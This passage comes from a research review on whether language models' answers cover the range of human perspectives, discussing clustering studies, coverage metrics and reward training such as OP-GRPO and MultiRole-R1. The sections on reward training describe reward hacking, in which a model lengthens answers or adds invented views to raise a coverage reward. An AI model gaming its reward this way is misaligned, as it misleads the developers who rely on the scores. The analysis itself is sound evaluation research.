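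They chose 100 books from the review site Goodreads, 20 in each of five genres, with data that ends in 2017 and so contains no text by chatbots. Of 1,500 human reviews per book, 1,000 served to define the clusters and 500 were held out for the comparison. The method has two levels:

1. Software splits the 1,000 reviews into sentences, embeds them and clusters them with HDBSCAN. Each cluster is an "aspect" of the book, such as its pace or its ending.
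2. Each review becomes a list of how many of its sentences fall in each aspect. K-means then sorts these lists into five groups, which Majer and colleagues call perspectives.

A perspective in this sense is a typical combination of aspects. It is broader than a position with a reason, and texts that share a perspective may take different stances. Majer and colleagues show one cluster that contains both "Read this book before you die" and a complaint that the book doesn't deserve its place on lists of top reads.

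Five models reviewed the same books in three ways: with a plain request at temperature 0.7, with the same request at temperature 1.5, and as a series of different characters (personas). The table shows the percentage of human clusters that each model's reviews reached.

| Model | Aspects: plain | Aspects: high temperature | Aspects: personas | Perspectives: plain | Perspectives: high temperature | Perspectives: personas |
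|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 41.4 | 51.9 | 65.5 | 35.9 | 40.8 | 50.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 71.8 | 76.9 | 97.9 | 28.5 | 29.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8 | 76.1 | 92.2 | 31.7 | 36.4 | 38.4 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 72.7 | 83.8 | 75.6 | 43.4 | 51.6 | 39.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59.3 | 74.4 | 69.1 | 38.4 | 44.7 | 44.4 |

The held-out human reviews covered 97.6% of the perspectives. A model's reviews of a book typically fell into only one or two of the five groups, while people's reviews fell into nearly all of them. Personas helped GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini and Llama most. Majer and colleagues write that personas improved aspect coverage more than temperature did on every model, but their figures show that temperature improved it more on both OLMo models.

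Sample size probably doesn't explain the gap. The study was designed to compare equal numbers of human and model reviews, though the paper lists 500 held-out reviews per book and 100 generated ones for the full set of books. If 5% of reviewers hold a perspective, a sample of 100 human reviews would miss it less than 1% of the time. So 100 human reviews would still cover far more than a third or a half of the perspectives, unless some were very rare.

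Most of the missing perspectives seem to be uncommon. The human reviews had an entropy of 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about what five groups would have if one contained 80% of the reviews and the other four contained 5% each. In that case, a model that wrote only the most common kind of review would resemble four out of five reviewers, but its coverage would be 20%.

The five groups may partly reflect review length. A one-line review has a count of 1 in a single aspect, while a long one has counts in many. If the clustering used raw counts, as the description suggests, it would tend to separate short reviews from long ones. Models asked for a book review probably write pieces of similar length, so they could miss a group just because they never write one-line reviews. The best result at the perspective level also came from the smallest model, OLMo 2 1B, at high temperature. Incoherent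 text may have raised its score, as it can with other diversity measures. Comparing human and model reviews of equal length would show how much of the gap comes from perspectives rather than length.

Models were also too positive. When GPT-4.1 mini wrote reviews without personas, their average sentiment was 0.92 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.03 for people's reviews. Its average rating was 4.07 stars, compared with 3.52 for people. With personas, its average rating fell to 3.48 stars, but its sentiment remained high at 0.66.

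Models might have missed perspectives because they had never read them. Majer and colleagues searched a large web crawl that helped train the OLMo models and estimated that it contained about 150,000 Goodreads reviews. They conclude that the models had seen enough variety to reproduce it. But for the 100 books in the study, the search found only 612 individual review pages, covering 77 titles. That is about eight for each of those titles, so the models may have had little direct evidence of what people thought of a particular book.

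### Which individual responses do models miss?

Clustering texts hides the differences within each cluster, so Zini Yang, Emily Wenger and Richard Jean So compare model outputs with individual human responses in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*. Their three tasks are naming uses for a rope, listing ten words that are as different as possible, and writing Harry Potter fan fiction of 200 to 250 words. None of the tasks involves giving opinions, but the method could apply to any collection of human answers.

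The researchers embed a human reference sample *H* and an equally large sample of model outputs *M*. They measure how far each human response is from its 15th nearest human neighbour and take the median of these distances as a radius, ε. A human response *h* counts as covered if at least one model output lies within that radius:

Coverage = |{*h* ∈ *H* : *d*(*h*, *M*) ≤ ε}| / |*H*|,

where *d*(*h*, *M*) is the distance from *h* to the nearest model output. A second score, the in-boundary rate, is the share of model outputs within ε of at least one human response. It plays the role of validity.

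In the paper's example, people suggest using a rope to "lasso cattle", to "lasso cows and steer", to "create a swing" and to "wear it as a belt". A model's three answers are lassoing cattle, making a swing and using the rope as a lash. The first answer covers two of the four human responses and the second covers one, so coverage is 3/4. Two of the model's three answers are close to something a person wrote, so the in-boundary rate is 2/3.

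The measure in effect weights coverage by prevalence, because a common idea counts once for every person who had it. In the invented survey where 60% of residents gave the clean air view, a model that wrote only about clean air could cover up to 60% of the responses but just one of the five perspectives.

Yang and colleagues got a human baseline by repeating the calculation with a second, held-out human sample in place of the model outputs. They tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters at two temperatures, giving ten configurations, and averaged the results over 50 random splits of the human data.

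| | Uses for a rope | Unrelated words | Fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage by held-out people | 0.889 | 0.894 | 0.885 |
| Coverage by models, average | 0.352 | 0.386 | 0.467 |
| Coverage by best configuration | 0.622 | 0.666 | 0.553 |
| In-boundary rate, people | 0.900 | 0.930 | 0.899 |
| In-boundary rate, models | 0.944 | 0.977 | 0.966 |

The second sample of people covered almost 90% of what the first did, so coverage of 1 isn't a realistic target. Every model configuration covered less than people did on every task. The models stayed where human answers were most concentrated, and their outputs were close to a human answer more often than people's own were. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 increased average coverage of rope uses from 0.208 to 0.495 and lowered the in-boundary rate from 0.971 to 0.917.

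The gap was widest for unusual responses. Yang and colleagues ranked the human responses from central (those with many close neighbours) to peripheral. The best configuration for the word task reached 75% as many responses as the held-out people overall, but only 24% as many among the most peripheral 30%. The figures were 70% and 41% for rope uses, and 62% and 41% for fan fiction. Peripheral responses were also harder for held-out people to reach, so the human baseline is essential here too.

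#### The fan fiction that models didn't reach

The researchers took the configuration with the best fan fiction coverage, Qwen2.5-7B at temperature 1.0, and compared the 1,085 human passages it covered with the 915 it missed.

| Feature of the human passage | Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Names a Harry Potter character | 89% | 60% |
| Names a Harry Potter setting | 37% | 18% |
| Includes characters from outside the series | 10% | 19% |
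| Average number of quoted passages | 8.1 | 5.6 |
| Share of sentence fragments | 26% | 34% |
| Relationship between a man and a woman | 32% | 26% |

The model covered stories that stay close to the books, with familiar names, places and plenty of dialogue. It more often missed fragmentary prose and stories with characters from outside the books. Romance and relationships between men were about as common in the stories it covered as in those it missed. The difference for relationships between a man and a woman was in the same direction for all five models, though it was small and not statistically significant for one of them.

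Some of this contrast may come from how the researchers collected the texts. They asked the models for a complete story, while the human passages were short texts from a fan fiction archive, written for readers who already knew the characters. Such readers need less explanation and may tolerate fragments. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate this effect from the models' habits with their data. The rope task mostly avoids this problem because both people and models were listing uses, although the models' prompt asked for "feasible" uses, which may have discouraged the strangest ones.

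A match does not always mean that two answers are similar. Two people and two judge models examined 600 pairs of nearest neighbours. For rope uses, they found 77% of the covered pairs clearly similar, compared with 23% of the uncovered ones. For fan fiction, 52% of the covered pairs clearly shared a theme and only 32% clearly shared an event. A covered story may have a near neighbour that tells a different story, so the fan fiction figures probably overstate the models' coverage. The ranking of people above models is more reliable, because it held with three embedding models and with every radius the researchers tried.

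### Can one long answer hold what many short ones hold?

Lake and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about chat models, because one long answer from Llama 2's chat version could include what the base version spread over several answers.

This could account for part of what Majer and colleagues found. If every review a model writes praises the plot, complains about the pace and recommends the book to fans of the genre, the reviews cover many aspects but always in the same combination, so they fall into one perspective group. Gemini with personas shows roughly this pattern, reaching 98% of the aspects and 34% of the perspectives. Such a review might serve a person who reads only one, and counting it as a single perspective penalises the kind of breadth that Overton pluralism requires.

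Gathering can't explain everything, however. GPT-4.1 mini covered only 41% of the aspects in 100 plain reviews. Majer and colleagues give no human figure for aspects, but Gemini reached 98%, so 100 reviews are probably enough to cover nearly all of them. In the rope task, each output was a phrase of one to five words, too short to combine ideas, and 2,000 phrases from the best configuration still missed 38% of the human responses.

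The comparisons also use different standards. Lake and colleagues compared a chat model with its own base version, so their comparison would miss any views that both versions lack. Their label "both" is also too coarse to show whether an answer includes the uncommon reasons that the later studies found missing. Their result supports the claim that training can put two stances into one answer, but it offers little evidence about a fifth or sixth perspective. OvertonBench's scores of 0.35 to 0.41 suggest that single answers from more recent models still leave most groups feeling unrepresented.

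### Does sameness across models change this?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues reported that one model's answers to a prompt resemble each other, and that different models' answers do too. This doesn't contradict Lake and colleagues, because identical answers can still have full coverage. But if every model omits disabled access from its account of the car ban, a reader won't find it by asking a second chatbot.

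Researchers disagree about how alike the models are. Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined three of the paper's central results. Its best-known example was that models' metaphors about time collapse into two clusters, but labeling each metaphor by what it compares time to contradicted this. The paper also used answers to unrelated prompts as its baseline for similarity, which is an easy standard to exceed. Much of the similarity comes from answering the same prompt, although some remains after allowing for that. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that prompting reliably raises measured diversity, whereas the paper had concluded that developers would need to change how they train models. They leave open whether the hivemind is real.

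The coverage studies indicate more directly what a second model adds. Yang and colleagues pooled all ten of their configurations while keeping the total number of outputs fixed. The mixture covered 0.561 of the rope uses (compared with 0.622 for the best single configuration), 0.676 of the word lists (compared with 0.666) and 0.544 of the fan fiction (compared with 0.553). Mixing models was therefore about as good as picking the best one. When they kept every output, the models had ten times as much text as the people, and coverage rose to between 79% and 89% of the human baseline. These were small open models, and some of the ten configurations differed only in temperature. Pooling helped more in OvertonBench, whose eight models came from several companies.

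## What happens when a model is trained on a coverage reward?

When a model leaves out views that people hold, its developer can try to train it to include more of them. In reinforcement learning, software gives each answer a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. A coverage score could serve as that reward, but this risks reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. For example, the model might learn to write lists like Answer B instead of conveying more of what people think.

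*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, by Yu Fu, Seongho Son and Ilija Bogunovic, reports an experiment of this kind on models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Their method, OP-GRPO, trains a model to present several perspectives even when the user doesn't ask for them.

### Building the reference sets

Fu and colleagues took their reference sets from ValuePrism, which contains lists of values, rights and duties written by GPT-4. They rewrote every item in a fixed template that starts with "In the perspective of" and the name of the value, followed by an explanation. Of the 31,028 situations, 16,123 had at least one redundant perspective. For example, a legal objection and a moral one could both be about a violation of property rights.

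To remove the redundancy, the researchers used an embedding model to flag pairs of explanations with a similarity above 0.65. The language model Qwen3-14B then judged each flagged pair three times, and the researchers deleted one perspective from any pair it classified as duplicates at least twice. On 100 human-labelled pairs, Qwen3-14B was right 90.5% of the time.

The researchers then dropped situations with only one or two perspectives left. For those with three or four, Qwen3-14B wrote enough new perspectives to make five, and annotators reviewed and edited them. By the published counts, this added 4,078 perspectives. The final dataset has 30,781 situations, and the share of situations without redundancy rose from 48.0% to 90.8%.

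Language models wrote these lists and people checked them, though the paper calls them "human reference perspectives". Some entries exist only because the researchers wanted at least five per situation. A high coverage score therefore means an answer matches a model's list of considerations, which is indirect evidence about what people think.

### Matching each line to one perspective

Calculating the reward requires software that can detect which reference perspectives an answer expresses. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned a small embedding model for this, using 15,328 sets of three texts: a perspective, a redundant version of it, and a distinct perspective on the same situation. Training pushed the first text's similarity to the redundant version above its similarity to the distinct perspective by a set margin.

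The software then matches the lines of an answer to the reference set in four steps:

1. It replaces frequent words from the question with placeholders, because a shared topic makes every pair look similar.
2. It calculates the similarity of every line to every reference perspective.
3. It takes the pair with the highest similarity. If this is at least 0.70, it records a match and removes both the line and the perspective.
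4. It repeats step 3 until no remaining pair reaches 0.70.

Fu and colleagues call this mutual-best greedy matching, because each side of an accepted pair must be the other's best available match. The pair with the highest similarity left in the table always meets that condition, so the mutual check never rejects a pair.

One-to-one matching stops an answer from earning credit for the same perspective twice, but it can match a restatement to a similar perspective instead. In Answer B, lines 1 and 4 both express the clean air perspective. Suppose their similarities to it are 0.85 and 0.80. The software matches line 1 to clean air, so line 4 can only be matched to a different perspective. If line 4's next highest similarity is 0.40, to street space, it stays unmatched and earns nothing. If that similarity is 0.72, the software matches line 4 to street space and credits the answer with a perspective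 it doesn't express.

The researchers tested the matching by paraphrasing reference perspectives and checking whether the software traced every paraphrase back to its source. The software traced all of them correctly in 94.4% of cases. The same matching with the original embedding model reached 90.9%, and the original model without one-to-one matching reached 72.8%. The best of four judge models reached 81.6% and took 16 times as long.

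Accuracy was 99.0% when the answer had no more lines than the reference set, but 86.7% when it had at least as many. The second case will be common in training, because nothing stops a model from writing extra lines. The test also used only clean paraphrases as matches, whereas a real answer may express half of a perspective or hint at it.

### The reward

The reward for an answer is

*R* = 1.5 × coverage + 0.3 × uniqueness + format.

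Coverage is the share of reference perspectives with a match. Uniqueness is the number of distinct clusters among the answer's lines divided by the number of lines, so it is 1 if no line repeats another. The format score is at most 0.2, with 0.1 for separating the list of perspectives from a summary with the right markers, 0.05 for using the template in every line, and 0.05 for reusing the names of the perspectives in the summary. Near-duplicate lines lower the format score by 0.2, but not below zero, so this penalty can only cancel the format marks.

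Before any reward training, each model imitated 16,000 examples that Qwen3-14B had written in this format. The summary is a paragraph for the reader. Coverage and uniqueness depend only on the list.

The training algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and the software converts each reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

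Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others, while a penalty discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. Only differences within the group matter, so if every answer in a group has the same coverage, differences in uniqueness and format alone determine which answers become more likely, however small their weights are.

### Scoring the car ban answers

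Suppose Answers A and B use the required format, with A's two perspectives on two lines, each with a long explanation. Answer C is the same as B, except that two new views replace the restatements in lines 4 and 5. The new views are that cars keep pigeons out of the squares and that a ban would make the city lose its motor show. Nobody in the residents' survey holds either view.

| | Coverage | Uniqueness | Validity | Reward without format | Reward with format |
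|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 2/5 | 2/2 | 2/2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Answer B | 3/5 | 4/6 | 3/4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Answer C | 3/5 | 6/6 | 3/6 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The last column assumes that all three answers get full format marks and that B gets the repeat penalty. If they formed a group, the average reward would be 1.2, and the advantages would be −0.71 for A and B and 1.41 for C. Training would make C more likely and both A and B less likely, although C has the lowest validity.

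The reward has no validity term, so it does not penalize unsupported views that are distinct. Adding such views can even raise the reward of an answer that repeats itself. Six more invented views would raise B's uniqueness from 4/6 to 10/12, and its reward without format from 1.10 to 1.15.

In the training runs, Fu and colleagues replaced the two continuous terms with steps. The coverage reward is 0.3 for any score above zero, 0.6 from a score of 0.2, 0.9 from 0.4, 1.2 from 0.6 and 1.5 from 0.8. The uniqueness reward is 0.3 only if no line is a repeat, 0.2 if uniqueness is above 0.8, and 0.1 if it is above 0.6. Without format, the total rewards become 1.2 for A, 1.3 for B and 1.5 for C. With format, they are 1.4, 1.3 and 1.7, so A moves ahead of B, but C's is still clearly the highest.

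The steps also remove any incentive for complete coverage. An answer with four of the five perspectives on the car ban earns as much as an answer with all five. If access were the hardest perspective to match, a model could omit it without lowering its reward. With ten perspectives in the reference set, it could omit two.

A reward could pair coverage with validity, as Wu and Bodhwani recommend for evaluation. The harmonic mean of the two is 0.57 for A, 0.67 for B and 0.55 for C, which puts C last. But the model would learn the gaps in the reference set. If the survey missed residents who care about the centre's motoring heritage, the model would learn to leave them out too. Neither version of the reward credits A for explaining who breathes the exhaust or how permits would help. A long explanation might even lower a line's similarity to a one-sentence reference.

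### Why the answers kept getting longer

Fu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B without the uniqueness term. For roughly the first 20 training steps, its answers were about as long as those of the model trained with the term. After that they kept getting longer, while the other model's answers levelled off. The researchers call this reward hacking because the model was lengthening its answers to raise its coverage reward without adding distinct, meaningful perspectives.

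They compared four weightings on situations with five and ten reference perspectives. The coverage figures are scores from a separate entailment model.

| Weight of coverage to uniqueness | Coverage, 5 perspectives | Coverage, 10 perspectives | Uniqueness, 5 perspectives | Uniqueness, 10 perspectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uniqueness term | 53.9 | 42.1 | 91.4 | 89.8 |
| 5 to 1 (the chosen setting) | 54.6 | 42.3 | 97.7 | 98.0 |
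| 3 to 1 | 48.8 | 37.1 | 98.5 | 98.7 |
| 1 to 1 | 43.7 | 32.0 | 99.0 | 99.2 |

Removing the uniqueness term hardly changed coverage, so the extra text brought no benefit that the entailment model could detect. The reward encourages longer answers because, under one-to-one matching, adding a line can never lower coverage and may raise it, either because the guess is good or because the software makes a false match. Fu and colleagues set no length penalty, only a limit of 8,000 tokens. The repeat penalty was presumably still part of the format score, but it didn't stop the answers from getting longer.

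The uniqueness term doesn't measure length, so its effect on length must be indirect. A longer list has more pairs of lines that the software might flag as duplicates. If each pair has a 1% chance of being flagged, a list of ten lines has a 36% chance of at least one flag, and a list of twenty has an 85% chance. With the stepped rewards, the first repeat in a list of six or more lines lowers the uniqueness reward by 0.1 and the format reward by up to 0.2, a combined loss of up to one full step of coverage. A model that could keep producing distinct views would avoid this loss and could write longer lists.

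Even without the uniqueness term, uniqueness was 91.4%, so most lines in the growing answers were not duplicates by this measure. The answers may have grown through wordier explanations or new views outside the reference set, neither of which the uniqueness term penalises.

Raising the weight of uniqueness above the chosen setting reduced coverage sharply for almost no gain. This is probably because a short list is the safest way to avoid repeats, and an answer with a single perspective has perfect uniqueness. The chosen ratio therefore balances the risk of too few perspectives against the risk of repeated ones, but the evidence for it comes from one small model.

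Two of the paper's sample answers suggest that the trained models still list more perspectives than the references warrant. One answer, about playing video games when there is no work to do, lists ten perspectives for a situation with five references, so at least five entries can't have earned any coverage. Three of the ten, on work-life balance, the right to leisure and the duty to self-care, defend taking time off. The other answer, about stealing from a corrupt government to repay its victims, has 13 entries for ten references. It lists the rule of law separately from the duty to uphold the law, and the right to property separately from the duty not to steal. Each entry gets one sentence in the list and about one in the summary.

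These answers resemble Answer B, but that is not evidence that a coverage reward alone leads to lists, because the models had already imitated 16,000 lists and the format reward encouraged them to keep to the template. Testing what a coverage reward does to ordinary prose would require a matching method that works on prose. Fu and colleagues chose the template partly because their similarity model is less reliable on text with mixed structures.

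### How much broader did the answers become?

The table compares the trained models with models that were explicitly told to cover several perspectives. The ValuePrism score is the average probability, as a percentage, that an entailment model assigned to the reference perspectives. The OvertonBench score is an automated estimate of the share of viewpoints covered.

| Model | ValuePrism: prompted | ValuePrism: trained | OvertonBench: prompted | OvertonBench: trained |
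|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.1 | 43.9 | 0.295 | 0.342 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.2 | 46.7 | 0.326 | 0.359 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 21.2 | 45.6 | 0.394 | 0.424 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3 | 47.2 | 0.337 | 0.428 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 34.0 | – | 0.421 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.2 | – | 0.441 | – |

Training produced large gains on ValuePrism but much smaller ones on OvertonBench, whose questions were not used in training. Compared with the untrained model given the explicit instruction, Qwen3-8B improved by 73% on ValuePrism and by 27% on OvertonBench. Without that instruction, the untrained model scored even lower on ValuePrism, at 21.0. GPT-5.4 scored below all four trained models on ValuePrism but above all four on OvertonBench. Part of what the models learned therefore seems specific to ValuePrism.

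The baseline prompt probably widened the gap on ValuePrism. It specified historical, technical, ethical, social, economic and future-oriented viewpoints in well-developed paragraphs, while the reference sets consist of values, rights and duties. The trained models had learned from thousands of such lists to name a "right to privacy" or a "duty to contribute". A fairer baseline prompt would have specified values, rights and duties, or included a few examples.

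Imitation could also explain some of the gain, since the main comparison includes no model that had only the imitation stage. But another experiment suggests that the reward mattered a great deal. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with the full matching software and with three weaker versions. On situations with five references, the model scored 54.6 with the full version, 39.4 without one-to-one matching, 42.0 without the fine-tuned embedding model, and 30.1 without either. The same model scored 33.2 with only the explicit prompt, so training on a poor detector of perspectives can be worse than asking for perspectives directly. Assuming all four versions began with the same imitation stage, the difference of over 24 points between the best and the worst comes from the quality of the reward.

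The scores depend on the entailment model. For Qwen2.5-3B on situations with five references, two other entailment models gave 43.1 and 71.6 instead of 54.6. The gain over the explicit prompt varied less, between 19 and 22 points with all three. With one of the alternative entailment models, two of the three trained models scored slightly lower on situations with ten references than Modular Pluralism, the system that combines several language models. So Fu and colleagues' statement that their models consistently outperformed Modular Pluralism isn't quite true.

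On OvertonBench, Fu and colleagues measured whether an answer included a person's view, instead of whether the person felt represented. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge whether the answer contains at least one clear perspective that matches the person's opinion, and told it not to mark the answer down for including other views. They describe this as a different definition of representation. It suits pluralistic answers better, and it removes the penalty that a list might incur if people found it thin or disliked seeing their view alongside the others. The scores are therefore not comparable with those from the human study, even though they fall in a similar range.

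Some results suggest that the improvement was real. The entailment score of the summaries rose during training while their length stayed stable, so the gains extended beyond the list that earned the reward. The advantage over prompting also held on prompts translated into Chinese. GPT-5.4 rated the trained Qwen3-8B's answers 4.73 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.37 for the prompted version. That average combines helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, so it can't show whether the answers became deeper.

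The paper calls the trained models concise, but the lengths it reports for them count only the summaries. These averaged 314 to 349 tokens, compared with up to 897 for prompted models. In the video game example, the list is about as long as the summary, so the model wrote roughly twice as much as was counted.

### MultiRole-R1: a reward for varied wording

*Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) rewards diversity without a reference set. Its method, MultiRole-R1, is for models with a reasoning mode. A model first names roles that are likely to disagree, such as a student, an educator and a parent for a question about online courses. It then reasons from each role separately, and the researchers join the reasoning from three roles into one chain. They train the model to imitate 2,700 of these chains, then train it with GRPO on a reward that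 combines accuracy and diversity.

For the diversity part, Wang and colleagues first tried the average embedding similarity between the opinions of different roles. They dropped it because it responded too much to wording and didn't fully capture differences in meaning. (The printed formula averages similarities, so it would be highest when the roles agreed, but this may be a misprint.) They replaced it with the average of eight surface measures, including the share of distinct words in a text, the variety of sentence lengths and types, the share of word sequences that occur only once, and the variety of function words such as articles and prepositions.

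None of the eight measures detects a position, so the replacement depends on wording even more than the embedding score did. For example, the share of distinct words can be higher for a restatement than for an opposing view. If "Shops would lose customers who drive" is followed by the restatement "Local businesses would suffer if drivers stayed away", 13 of the 14 words are distinct, for a score of 0.93. If it is followed by the opposing view "Shops would gain customers who walk", only eight of the 12 are distinct, for a score of 0.67.

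Wang and colleagues also counted opinions directly. Their questions are multiple-choice, so they counted how many different options appeared in one chain of reasoning.

| Training | Global opinions | Ethics | Social bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with extended reasoning | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Imitation | 1.91 | 1.38 | 1.41 |
| Imitation, then accuracy reward | 1.73 | 1.32 | 1.39 |
| Imitation, then accuracy and diversity rewards | 2.07 | 1.41 | 1.44 |

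They conclude that the method genuinely expands perspectives. Most of the expansion came from imitating chains with several roles. The accuracy reward alone reduced the number of opinions, but adding the diversity reward reversed the loss and added a small gain. The best evidence comes from the global opinion questions, which different countries answered differently. The ethics and bias questions are weaker evidence because each has one correct answer for every role, so a second option means that at least one role was wrong. The options also record only stances, not the reasons for them.

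In the paper's results, the surface score doesn't track these counts. When imitation raised the number of opinions above one, the surface score fell in nine of the 12 combinations of model and question set. On the global opinion questions, for example, Qwen3-8B's score dropped from 79.0 to 77.1.

Wang and colleagues validated the score against three doctoral students' ratings of diversity and report agreement of 0.88 to 0.95. Recalculating the agreement for two of the models gives the same values (0.88 and 0.93), and each is a correlation between only six pairs of averages, one pair per question set. The agreement therefore shows that the score was generally higher for the kinds of question on which the students rated the reasoning as more varied, such as ethics compared with school mathematics. It doesn't show that the score can be used to identify which of two answers to the same question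 contains more perspectives.

The diversity reward may have more influence than its weight suggests. When all the answers in a group are equally accurate, accuracy alone gives GRPO no training signal. Differences in diversity restore one, which Wang and colleagues welcome. But dividing by the standard deviation magnifies those differences, and in such groups the model learns only to vary its wording. Four equally accurate answers with diversity scores of 0.80, 0.82, 0.84 and 0.86 get advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 whether diversity makes up 1% of the reward or 50%.

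The paper also includes a proof that the diversity reward leaves the best possible behaviour unchanged. The proof assumes that the reward adds up to the same total for every finished answer to a question. But the reward used in the paper is based on the vocabulary of the finished text, so its total can differ between answers and the proof doesn't apply.

Length fell here, whereas it rose in the OP-GRPO run without a uniqueness term. The reasoning averaged 1,573 words after imitation training, 850 after training for accuracy, and 658 when the diversity reward was added. Models trained only by imitation tended to repeat their answers, which lowers several of the surface measures. Whether rewarding breadth makes output longer therefore depends on whether an additional line can raise the score and whether a repeated line lowers it.

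### Training towards a mix of perspectives

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) proposes a different method, which does not encourage longer lists. Its experiments suggest that one-sided training narrows the perspectives in a model's default answers and also makes the model harder to steer towards others. To counter this, the developer specifies a target mix of perspectives for questions that call for pluralism. Training then maximises the ordinary reward while keeping the frequency of each perspective across the model's answers within a set tolerance of the target. Compared with unrestricted training, this changes how often each perspective appears, but not which answers the model is more likely to give within a perspective.

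For the car ban, the target could be the survey's shares, with clean air in 60% of answers and access in 2%. This target would exclude invented views, and a developer could deliberately raise the share for access. But this is distributional pluralism, so a resident who asks once may see only clean air. A coverage reward at least aims to show each reader both views.

Neither kind of reward accounts for a user who argues back. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* proposes adding a second turn to tests of pluralism, in which the user puts standard pressure on the model, and scoring both answers together. OP-GRPO's coverage tests score only a first answer, so they would not detect a model that included disabled residents' access but dropped it as soon as the user called it an excuse. For training, the paper proposes rewarding a model for changing its position only when the user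 offers new evidence or a new argument.

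## How can breadth with depth be told from a list of thin viewpoints?

Answer B names more of the residents' perspectives on the car ban, while Answer A explains each of its two and connects them. A coverage reward measures only how many of the perspectives an answer names. An answer with multi-perspective depth would develop several distinct perspectives and relate them to each other. Psychologists have long measured something close to multi-perspective depth, though the term isn't an established name for a score or a reward.

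### Integrative complexity

Integrative complexity is a score for the structure of a person's thinking about an issue, based on what they say or write. *The Language of Dialogue Is Complex* (2019) follows the psychologists Suedfeld, Tetlock and Streufert in defining it by two processes. Differentiation is recognising that an issue has several perspectives, and integration is showing how those perspectives are connected. Trained coders score a passage from 1 to 7:

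| Score | Differentiation | Integration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none |
| 2 | emerging | none |
| 3 | explicit | none |
| 4 | explicit | emerging |
| 5 | explicit | explicit |
| 6 | explicit | explicit, at a high level |
| 7 | explicit | explicit, with groups of perspectives in a hierarchy |

A coder would probably give Answer B a 3, because it states points on both sides without connecting them. Answer A deserves about a 5, because its proposal for permits directly relates the two perspectives. A strict coder might give it a 4, since only one sentence does this.

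The scale doesn't measure breadth. Two perspectives are enough for a 3, and adding twenty more unconnected lines to B wouldn't change its score. It also doesn't measure whether anyone holds the perspectives. An answer that reconciled the pigeons in the squares with the city's motor show could score 5 with zero coverage. Integrative complexity is therefore useful alongside coverage and validity, but it can't replace them.

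Scoring by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. *The Language of Dialogue Is Complex* trained a model on features of sentence structure and tested it on the official exam for human coders. Its F1 score was almost 25% higher than that of previous approaches. This shows progress over earlier software, but not how close the scores are to a trained coder's. F1 also penalizes scoring a 5 as a 4 just as much as scoring it as a 1. A scorer that relies on sentence structure would also be risky as a reward, because a model could learn to write "although" and "on the other hand" without connecting any ideas.

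An older program, AutoIC, separately scores dialectical complexity, which comes from weighing opposing views, and elaborative complexity, which comes from developing one view. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) applied it to the reasons people gave for their forecasts. In earlier comparisons of this kind, dialectical complexity was one of the two strongest predictors of a forecaster's accuracy. The score therefore seems to capture something useful about reasoning, but this doesn't show whether the software agrees with human coders.

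Length can easily distort such scores. *Automated Generation of Complexity-Validated Decision Scenarios Using Large Language Models* (2026) used judges from five model families to rate the complexity of written decision scenarios, on a different scale. The judges agreed almost perfectly, with an intraclass correlation of 0.997 out of a maximum of 1. Yet according to the paper, the score doesn't cleanly separate complexity from text length. Some overlap is unavoidable because complex situations take more words to describe, so a fair comparison of depth needs answers of similar length.

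### Tests that a bare list should fail

#### Coverage at a fixed length

Holding length constant removes the advantage of answers that cover more only because they are longer, but it doesn't detect a short list of thin viewpoints. Answer B is 45 words long, and its first three lines cover three perspectives in 18 words. In 45 words, Answer A might cover only clean air, so B would win by three perspectives to one.

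For a thin list to fail, a perspective has to count only if the answer develops it. Let *s*ᵢ be the number of distinct statements that an answer makes about perspective *i* in the reference set *R*. Coverage at level *k* is then

Coverage*ₖ* = |{*i* ∈ *R* : *s*ᵢ ≥ *k*}| / |*R*|.

| Statements required per perspective | Answer A | Answer B, restatements merged | Answer B, not merged |
|---|---|---|---|
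| 1 | 2/5 | 3/5 | 3/5 |
| 2 | 2/5 | 0/5 | 2/5 |
| 3 | 2/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |

Answer A makes three statements about clean air and at least three about access. Answer B scores higher than A when a viewpoint needs only one statement to count, but lower when it needs two (level 2), provided the scorer merges restatements. Without merging, the answers tie at level 2, because B says twice that shops would suffer and the repetition is counted as developing the point.

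#### Coverage gained per added item

Another test is to go through an answer item by item and record how much coverage each one adds. The first three lines of B each add 0.20, and the last three add nothing. This catches padding, such as the increasingly long answers that OP-GRPO produced without its uniqueness term. It wouldn't catch a list of only B's first three lines, because each of them adds as much coverage as each of A's two perspectives.

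#### Reasons, evidence and links

Counting statements also rewards weak ones. A model could support the clean air view with "fumes are unpleasant", "nobody likes fumes" and an invented statistic. A scorer therefore needs to check whether each statement is true, bears on the perspective, and gives a reason, evidence or a limit. Links between perspectives need a separate check, because an answer can develop five views in five isolated paragraphs. One way to check is to ask a judge model to quote a sentence that relates two perspectives. It could quote the sentence about permits from A, but B has no such sentence.

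#### The ideological Turing test

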